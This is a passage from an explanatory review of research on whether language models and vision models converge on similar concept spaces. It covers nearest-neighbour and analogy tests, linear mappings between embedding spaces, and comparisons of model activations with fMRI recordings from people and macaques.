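Huh and colleagues base their mathematical argument on how often things occur together. Suppose lemons appear in 1 in 100 scenes, knives in 1 in 50, and both in 1 in 1,000. If the two were unrelated, both would appear in only 1 in 5,000. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) expresses the difference:

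PMI(lemon, knife) = ln [P(lemon and knife) / (P(lemon) × P(knife))] = ln 5 ≈ 1.6

Under certain conditions, contrastive training like CLIP's produces representations whose dot products equal the pointwise mutual information (PMI) plus a constant. PMI measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance. If every scene produced one photograph and one description, and neither lost any information, lemons and knives would occur together equally often in the photographs and the descriptions. A text model and an image model would then learn the same similarities.

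Real descriptions don't meet that condition. For example, phrases such as "white elephant" make the two words appear together more often in speech than white elephants appear in the world. Huh and colleagues accept that such losses limit how closely the spaces can match. They mention the experience of a total solar eclipse, which may be impossible to put into words, and a belief in free speech, which is hard to show in a picture.

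### What the nearest-neighbour tests found

To compare real models, Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they found the ten others that a vision model placed closest to it, and the ten captions that a language model placed closest to its caption. The score is the average proportion of neighbours the two lists share:

score = (1/n) Σᵢ |image neighbours of i ∩ caption neighbours of i| / 10

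Unrelated models would score about 0.01. Language models that were better at predicting text generally scored higher, but the highest score was only 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 is noise or a real difference.

Some of the apparent convergence came from the measures themselves. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that models that represent each input with a longer list of numbers can score higher on many similarity measures, even when their representations are unrelated. Deeper models also have an advantage, because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs. To correct for both effects, they shuffled the pairing of images and captions and measured the scores produced by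 chance. The correction lowered the correlation between language models' ability and centred kernel alignment, which compares whole tables of similarities, from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for shared nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. Better language models do seem to match vision models more closely in which things they place near each other, but there is little sign that they match more closely in the distances between all things.

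Sharing neighbours is also easier when there are few candidates. In a small collection, the nearest match to a photograph of a car may be any other vehicle. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million pairs in *Back into Plato's Cave*, and the score for a typical text model paired with an image model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Two models of the same kind still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. With so many cars available, a vision model may pick one in the same pose, while a language model may pick a caption that names the same make. The score held steady when the researchers counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours instead of the nearest ten, so the models agree much more on the broad arrangement than on the details.

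Koepke and colleagues also found that, among recent language models, better scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning no longer came with a closer match to vision models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attribute much of this to poor captions. Across 21 language models, general knowledge correlated with the match to vision models at 0.46 on short, noisy Wikipedia captions and at 0.66 on careful descriptions written by people. The correlation was still 0.59 when the researchers cut those descriptions to a tenth of their length. But they again used 1,024 image-caption pairs at a time, so their result supports a continuing trend only in broad agreement between the models.

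With good captions, separately trained text and image models scored above 0.3, higher than CLIP's jointly trained encoders. A newer vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-Embedding, scored higher still. Models can evidently reach this level of agreement without joint training, although joint training may increase it.

The kind of text a model is trained on can matter more than the model's size. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) reports on a text model with 109 million parameters, trained on the text accompanying 940 million web images. It scored 0.184 on the original Wikipedia test, while Qwen2.5, with 72 billion parameters, scored 0.154. Text written to accompany pictures probably contains more detail about what is visible than most writing does. Choosing such text may therefore give developers some of what they would otherwise seek from images or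 scale.

### Analogies that hold in text but not in pictures

Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, argue that scale cannot remove the remaining differences, because they come from the data. Their argument uses a familiar property of word representations: the step from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman". Suppose a linear map T could turn every concept's position in the text space into its position in the image space. Linear maps preserve sums and differences, so if

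queen − king = woman − man

in the text space, then

T(queen) − T(king) = T(queen − king) = T(woman − man) = T(woman) − T(man)

and the analogy must hold in the image space too. Their theorem extends this to any weighted sum of concepts. A linear map from one space to the other exists if and only if every sum that comes to zero in the first also comes to zero in the second. If the spaces matched in both directions, they would have to contain exactly the same analogies.

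The researchers tested 15,455 analogies among 746 concepts. For the vision models, they represented each concept by the average of several images, usually five to ten. An analogy counted as solved if the right answer was among the ten concepts closest to the calculated position. All the text embedding models solved more than 75% of the analogies, while all the vision models solved less than 45%.

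The analogies came from a list designed for word representations, which probably explains part of the gap. Many concern places, such as Paris and France, and no ordinary photograph of Paris shows that it is the capital. Vision models may therefore have failed because they lacked facts that people mostly learn through language. A list based on shape or texture might favour them instead.

The theorem is also stricter than the test, because it concerns exact equations and real analogies hold only approximately. In a space with more dimensions than concepts, there may be no exact equations to satisfy, and a linear map can then fit every concept by memorising it. A more informative test is whether a map learned from some concepts works for others. Gideoni and colleagues tested this with vision and language models that had each already learned certain objects, such as zebras and pizzas. They left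 those objects out of the captioned images used to connect the models. The table shows how often the combined models then recognised the missing objects.

| Combined model | Objects left out | Objects included |
|---|---|---|
| Matching images with text, 210 million parameters | 3.8% | 81.0% |
| Writing captions, 210 million parameters | 1.2% | 84.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion parameters | 21.5% | 87.3% |

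Harnad's imagined learner could recognise a zebra from a description alone. LLaVA's language model could still say what a zebra was, but LLaVA described one zebra as a black and white striped giraffe. The larger model may have scored better because of its scale, or because the filter missed some examples. In an earlier run, about 20 captions with the spelling "tooth brush" were enough to make the model recognise toothbrushes much more often.

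A different method gave more support to the idea of a shared space. For each word, Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, calculated the change to a model's activations that would most increase its tendency to produce that word. They used 1,446 words to fit a rotation from the text-only Llama 3.1 to the vision-language model Qwen3-VL, and the rotation also worked for words left out of the fit. When they rotated the difference between Llama's changes for "elephant" and "dog" and added it to Qwen3-VL's activations for a photograph of a dog, Qwen3-VL answered "elephant".

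Rotations also worked between language models and image classifiers trained without text. They raised the intended object's score above almost all others. But those classifiers had learned to sort pictures into 1,000 named categories, so human language had influenced which pictures they grouped together. Pushing a model towards an object is also an easier test than recognising one in a picture. The two studies are compatible if the spaces correspond well enough for a rough translation but not for a reliable one.

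### Whether the shared space is the human one

Huh and colleagues hypothesise that models are converging on the structure of the world. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reason that if brains represent the same world, models should also become more like brains. But people may organise things to suit their own needs, and models need not converge on that organisation. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* accepts that different models have similar spaces but rejects the claim that they are converging on reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that statistical similarity alone cannot establish what a model's representations are about.

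An image-only model is also a poor substitute for a person, because it relies more than people do on how things look. A language model could therefore become more similar to a vision model while becoming less similar to people.

*Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* provides a more direct test, using people's arrangements of photographs and of sentences describing them. The researchers trained two networks with the same design on the same images. One learned to name the categories in a scene from an image, and the other learned to predict from the image how MPNet, a language model, represented the scene's caption. The second network matched both sets of people's arrangements better.

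The network also matched people's judgements of the photographs better than MPNet's own representations of the captions did, but it had no such advantage for judgements of the sentences. A likely explanation is that language training gave the network a human-like way to organise scenes, while the photographs supplied details missing from the captions, which didn't help when people judged only the sentences. However, the network also received the photographs during the test, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of image training.

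The human standard here is also an average across people. The averaged tables for photographs and sentences matched closely, but one person's table for photographs typically correlated with another's for sentences at only about 0.16. Much of this gap must be noise, since each person made relatively few judgements, but some may reflect real differences between people.

In *Multimodal Human Perception of Object Dimensions*, Burger, Varlet and colleagues (2025) tested whether adding text to a vision network helps predict human concepts. They used the vision network CORnet-S and the text-only model BERT to predict 1,853 objects' weights on 49 dimensions recovered from human choices. Adding BERT to the network's early layers improved the predictions, but adding it to the late layers, which already predicted the dimensions best, helped little. The late layers may already contain much of the information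 BERT has about the objects. But the researchers kept the number of predictors at 200, so adding 100 from BERT meant dropping 100 from the vision network, and this loss may have offset some of the benefit of text.

### Whether the remaining difference is sensory

If text models differ from image models only because captions leave out what things look like, longer captions should close the gap. Koepke and colleagues tested this with descriptions of up to 500 words. The match between text and image models improved at first but levelled off at 100 to 250 words. In a representational similarity analysis, this plateau was only 51% to 58% as high as the match between two vision models. Even long descriptions can omit visual detail, but the models may also give different weight to details they both have, such as a car's pose and its make.

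The failed analogies about cities and countries are a clearer case of a non-sensory difference, because the vision models lacked knowledge that text provides. Adding images to a language model would do little to remove such a difference.

A text-only model can also hold more information about appearance than its usual representations reflect. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) gave captions to text-only Qwen3 models and prompted them to imagine seeing or hearing what each caption described. They then averaged each model's activations over the continuation it wrote. Prompting the largest model to imagine seeing brought its concept space closer to that of DINOv2, a network trained only on images, and further from that of a network trained on sound. Prompting it to imagine hearing had the opposite effect.

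One caption described an Asian dish of fried rice wrapped in an omelette. Without the instruction to see, the model wrote about where the dish was popular, and the caption's nearest neighbours included a lizard and a cultural centre. With the instruction, the model wrote about the omelette and the shrimp, and the nearest neighbours were other dishes. Removing sensory words from the continuations weakened the match, but adding random visual words to captions didn't improve it, so the details had to suit the scene.

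The instructions did not help when the model only read the caption and wrote nothing. The model apparently had to put the visual details into words before they affected the comparison, much as GPT-3.5 chose by colour only when told to consider it. Larger Qwen3 models matched DINOv2 better under the same instruction, so scale seems to help models supply those details better from text.

Wang and colleagues did not compare these representations with human similarity judgements, so the shift towards DINOv2 may not make the concepts more human-like. When a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 answered yes-or-no questions about pictures from captions alone, asking it to imagine seeing the scene raised its score slightly, from 64.8% to 67.1%.

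## Brain recordings as a second test

A language model could rate lemons as people do because its training text included published ratings or discussions of them. Brain responses are harder to imitate, since almost nobody writes about how activity in each part of the brain changes when a person reads the word "lemon". Researchers compare the recordings with the model's activations, so the model also doesn't have to understand a question or use a rating scale.

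The studies below mostly use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity, in small cubes of the brain called voxels. Researchers can apply representational similarity analysis (RSA), treating the activity across many voxels as a concept's position. They can also fit an encoding model, which predicts a single voxel's response from a model's activations x:

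predicted response = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

They fit the weights w on most of the stimuli, with a penalty on large weights, and then correlate the predicted and actual responses to the remaining stimuli. An encoding model can give little weight to activations unrelated to the brain's response, whereas RSA includes them all.

### Words in sentences and with pictures

In *Vision-Language Models Align with Human Neural Representations in Concept Processing*, Bavaresco, de Heer Kloots and colleagues (2024) used brain recordings from 16 people thinking about the meaning of 180 words. People saw each word in six sentences and, in another condition, with six pictures. The researchers used RSA to compare ten models with activity in two sets of brain regions, one involved in language and one in vision.

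For the sentences, the models received the same text as people and no pictures. VisualBERT and LXMERT, another early vision-language model, matched the brain recordings better than BERT did. The newer IDEFICS2 and LLaVA-NeXT were not reliably better than Mistral and Llama 3, the language models they are built on. All the correlations were low, at most 0.10.

On the recordings of people looking at pictures, every vision-language model beat its text-only counterpart, and VisualBERT reached 0.48 in the visual regions. But the vision-language models were also given the pictures, so the researchers repeated the test on the same recordings with only the words as input. The table compares the vision-language models with their text-only counterparts in this words-only test.

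| Vision-language model | Text-only counterpart | Words in sentences | Words alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualBERT | BERT | better | better |
| LXMERT | BERT | better | better |
| IDEFICS2 | Mistral | no reliable advantage | better |
| LLaVA-NeXT | Llama 3 | no reliable advantage | worse in visual regions |
| ALIGN | BERT | no reliable advantage | worse |

Bavaresco and colleagues conclude that some models, such as LXMERT and IDEFICS2, learned more human-like concepts from image training. The evidence for LXMERT is hard to interpret because its developers trained its language component from scratch instead of starting from BERT. LXMERT also can't run without an image, so the researchers gave it random noise in place of one. IDEFICS2 did better than Mistral only on single words, which are an unusual input for a model trained on continuous text. Captions are often short, so image training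 may simply have made IDEFICS2 better at very short inputs.

### The opposite result for isolated nouns

In *Experiential Semantic Information and Brain Alignment*, Bavaresco and Fernández (2025) found that text-only models did better. The study used brain recordings of 36 people reading 320 nouns, and ratings of the same nouns on 48 aspects of experience, such as vision, hand action and unpleasantness.

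The study's most closely matched models were SimCSE and MCSE. Both are versions of BERT with further training on a million Wikipedia sentences, but MCSE also learned to match 83,000 images with their captions. SimCSE's similarities had a correlation of 0.52 with those from the experience ratings, compared with 0.45 for MCSE. SimCSE also matched the brain recordings better. BERT did best of all the models, with correlations of 0.53 for the ratings and 0.23 for the brain recordings. VisualBERT's correlation with the brain recordings was about half of BERT's. CLAP, which was trained on sound, scored close to zero on both.

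The conflict is sharpest for BERT and VisualBERT, whose order reversed between the two studies.

| | Bavaresco and colleagues | Bavaresco and Fernández |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 180, including verbs and adjectives | 320 nouns, half for objects and half for events |
| What people saw | each word with a sentence or picture | each word alone |
| What people did | thought about its meaning | rated how often they encounter the thing |
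| Brain regions | language and visual networks | a network for word meaning |
| Models' text input | the same sentences, or the word alone | the word in general-purpose sentences |
| Better match | VisualBERT | BERT |

Bavaresco and Fernández suggest that a noun on its own may not bring enough sensory detail to mind for an image-trained model to have an advantage. That could explain the brain results, but not why BERT also matched the experience ratings better, since those ratings didn't come from brain scans.

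The choice of words probably explains more. For object nouns, BERT and VisualBERT didn't differ reliably in how well they matched the brain, so BERT's overall lead came mainly from events. Captions describe visible scenes, and training on them may have shifted the representations of less concrete words away from their usual meanings. The ratings also include properties such as pleasantness and time, which photographs show poorly. However, the choice of words can't explain everything, because SimCSE still beat MCSE on object nouns. Rewriting the input sentences to resemble captions improved every model's match with the brain but left the text-only models ahead.

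The studies also disagree about whether image training added anything new. After Bavaresco and Fernández removed the similarities that each vision-language model shared with its text-only counterpart, the remaining similarities did not correlate with the brain data. In a similar analysis of the sentence data, Bavaresco and colleagues found that most models' correlations with the language regions did not drop significantly, and took this as evidence that the correlations came from image training. But when the original correlation is only about 0.1, even a substantial drop is hard to detect.

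### Brain regions that respond to a concept in any format

Regions for language or vision may respond to the form in which a concept appears as well as to the concept itself. Ryskina, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities*, looked for places where the form matters less. They used the same 180 words, which people had seen in sentences, with pictures and in clouds of related words. For each voxel, they calculated

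consistency = [r(sentences, pictures) + r(sentences, clouds) + r(clouds, pictures)] / 3

where each r is the correlation between the voxel's responses to the 180 concepts in two formats. A voxel that responds strongly to "bird" and weakly to "art" in all three formats would score highly. Consistent voxels clustered in three regions of the left hemisphere, one of which is involved in vision and responds little to language.

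Across 15 models, encoding models predicted the more consistent voxels better, even in that visual region. This suggests that the models' activations contain information about concepts as well as wording, but it isn't evidence in favour of image training. In an RSA with text-only input, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL matched these regions about as well as the text-only models they came from. Adding pictures to the input improved the match, most of all in the visual region.

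In the natural-reading study by Wu and colleagues, the two kinds of model also tied overall, though image training had a slight advantage on strongly visual sentences. In 52 people reading science articles, the models in each main pair differed by well under 0.01 across the whole cortex, on a scale close to that of a correlation. The vision-language versions of Qwen2 and DeepSeek were modestly better at predicting when readers' eyes jumped back to earlier words. It isn't obvious why image training would help with that, and the further training may have changed the models in other ways.

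Multimodal models have a clearer advantage when they receive more than text. In Oota, Pahwa and colleagues (2025), *Multi-Modal Brain Encoding Models for Multi-Modal Stimuli*, models given both video and sound were better than video-only models at predicting activity in several language and visual brain regions of six people watching films. The study had no text-only language model, so it can't show whether training on images changes the concepts a model uses when reading.

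### Scale and the language network

The evidence on scale is also mixed. Ryskina and colleagues found no clear effect of size within the GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families, though none of these models had more than 7 billion parameters. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* that larger models do match the brain better. According to Xie and Alanwar, models that predict the next word better also predict brain responses to sentences better, and the strongest models explain nearly all the variation that any model could.

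The method may explain part of this disagreement. Larger models usually have longer lists of activations, which give an encoding model more predictors, so its predictions can improve even if the overall concept space becomes no more human-like. Xie and Alanwar also cite evidence that the word probabilities of larger models fit people's reading times worse. They add that the brain's language network "is not the whole mind", so matching it closely is weak evidence that a model captures how lemons look or taste to people.

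### Text-only models and the visual cortex

A text-only model can even predict brain activity in people who are looking at pictures. In *High-level visual representations in the human brain* (Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2025), eight people each viewed thousands of photographs in a scanner. The language model MPNet's representations of the photographs' captions predicted activity across the higher visual areas. The researchers could also use brain activity to find a suitable caption among 3.1 million.

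Full captions matched the brain recordings better than lists of the objects in each scene, so the result depends on more than naming objects. But the captions given to MPNet were written by people who had seen the photographs. Its developers had also tuned it on captions from the collection that these photographs came from, training it to give similar representations to different captions of the same picture. MPNet never received an image, but this tuning could have taught it which descriptions fit the same scene.

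Doerig and colleagues trained a network on 48,000 other photographs to predict MPNet's representations of their captions. The network matched the brain recordings better than MPNet's representations did, and better than an identical network trained to name objects. The models had ranked in the same order when compared with people's arrangements of photographs by similarity. The brain evidently retains visual information that the captions leave out, such as where things are, but the network again received the photographs as input during the test.

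The result also depends on the captions and the language model. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues, 2026) tested six kinds of caption with five text-only models. Models tuned to represent the meaning of whole sentences consistently did better than Llama 3.1 and GPT-2, which predict the next word. The best combinations of caption and model matched the brain's pattern of similarities about as well as image networks did, but both explained less than half of the variation that a perfect model could.

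The only language models that Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla (2026) tested in *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* were next-word models. These models matched a region at the side of the brain that responds to people and animals, and matched it better than image networks did. In early visual areas and in regions that represent the layout of a scene, the language models' correlations were near zero or negative. The researchers suggest that other studies found a positive match in these areas because their models were tuned for sentence similarity. If so, changing how a text-only model is tuned can make it match the visual brain much better without any image training.

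### What a match with the brain can establish

Monkeys are a useful check because they have no language. Conwell, McMahon and colleagues (2025), in *Monkey See, Model Knew*, used the same 1,000 photographs to predict activity in the visual cortex of four people and six macaques. Text-only models received captions, while the other models received the photographs. The table shows the average correlation between predicted and actual activity.

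| Part of the visual cortex | Image-only models | Models trained on images and captions | Text-only models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher areas, people | 0.365 | 0.365 | 0.332 |
| Higher areas, macaques | 0.441 | 0.415 | 0.338 |
| Early areas, people | 0.335 | 0.333 | 0.178 |
| Early area, one macaque | 0.341 | 0.348 | 0.107 |

Text-only models predicted the higher areas about equally well in both species, so the match can't depend on the brain having learned language. Conwell and colleagues attribute it to regularities in the visual world that descriptions also preserve. Models trained on both images and captions did no better than models trained on images alone.

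Much of what brains and models share is probably broad categories, which can produce a high score by themselves. Suppose a brain region's similarities are 0.9 for a lemon and a lime, 0.7 for a hammer and a saw, and 0.1 for each pair of a fruit and a tool. A model that represented only whether something is a fruit or a tool would give similarities of 1, 1 and 0. Across the six pairs, its correlation with the brain would be above 0.98, even though it represented nothing about colour, taste or weight. A text-only model and a vision-language model could both reach that score while having very different concepts of a lemon. If image training then taught one of them exactly how yellow a lemon is, its score could rise by at most 0.02.
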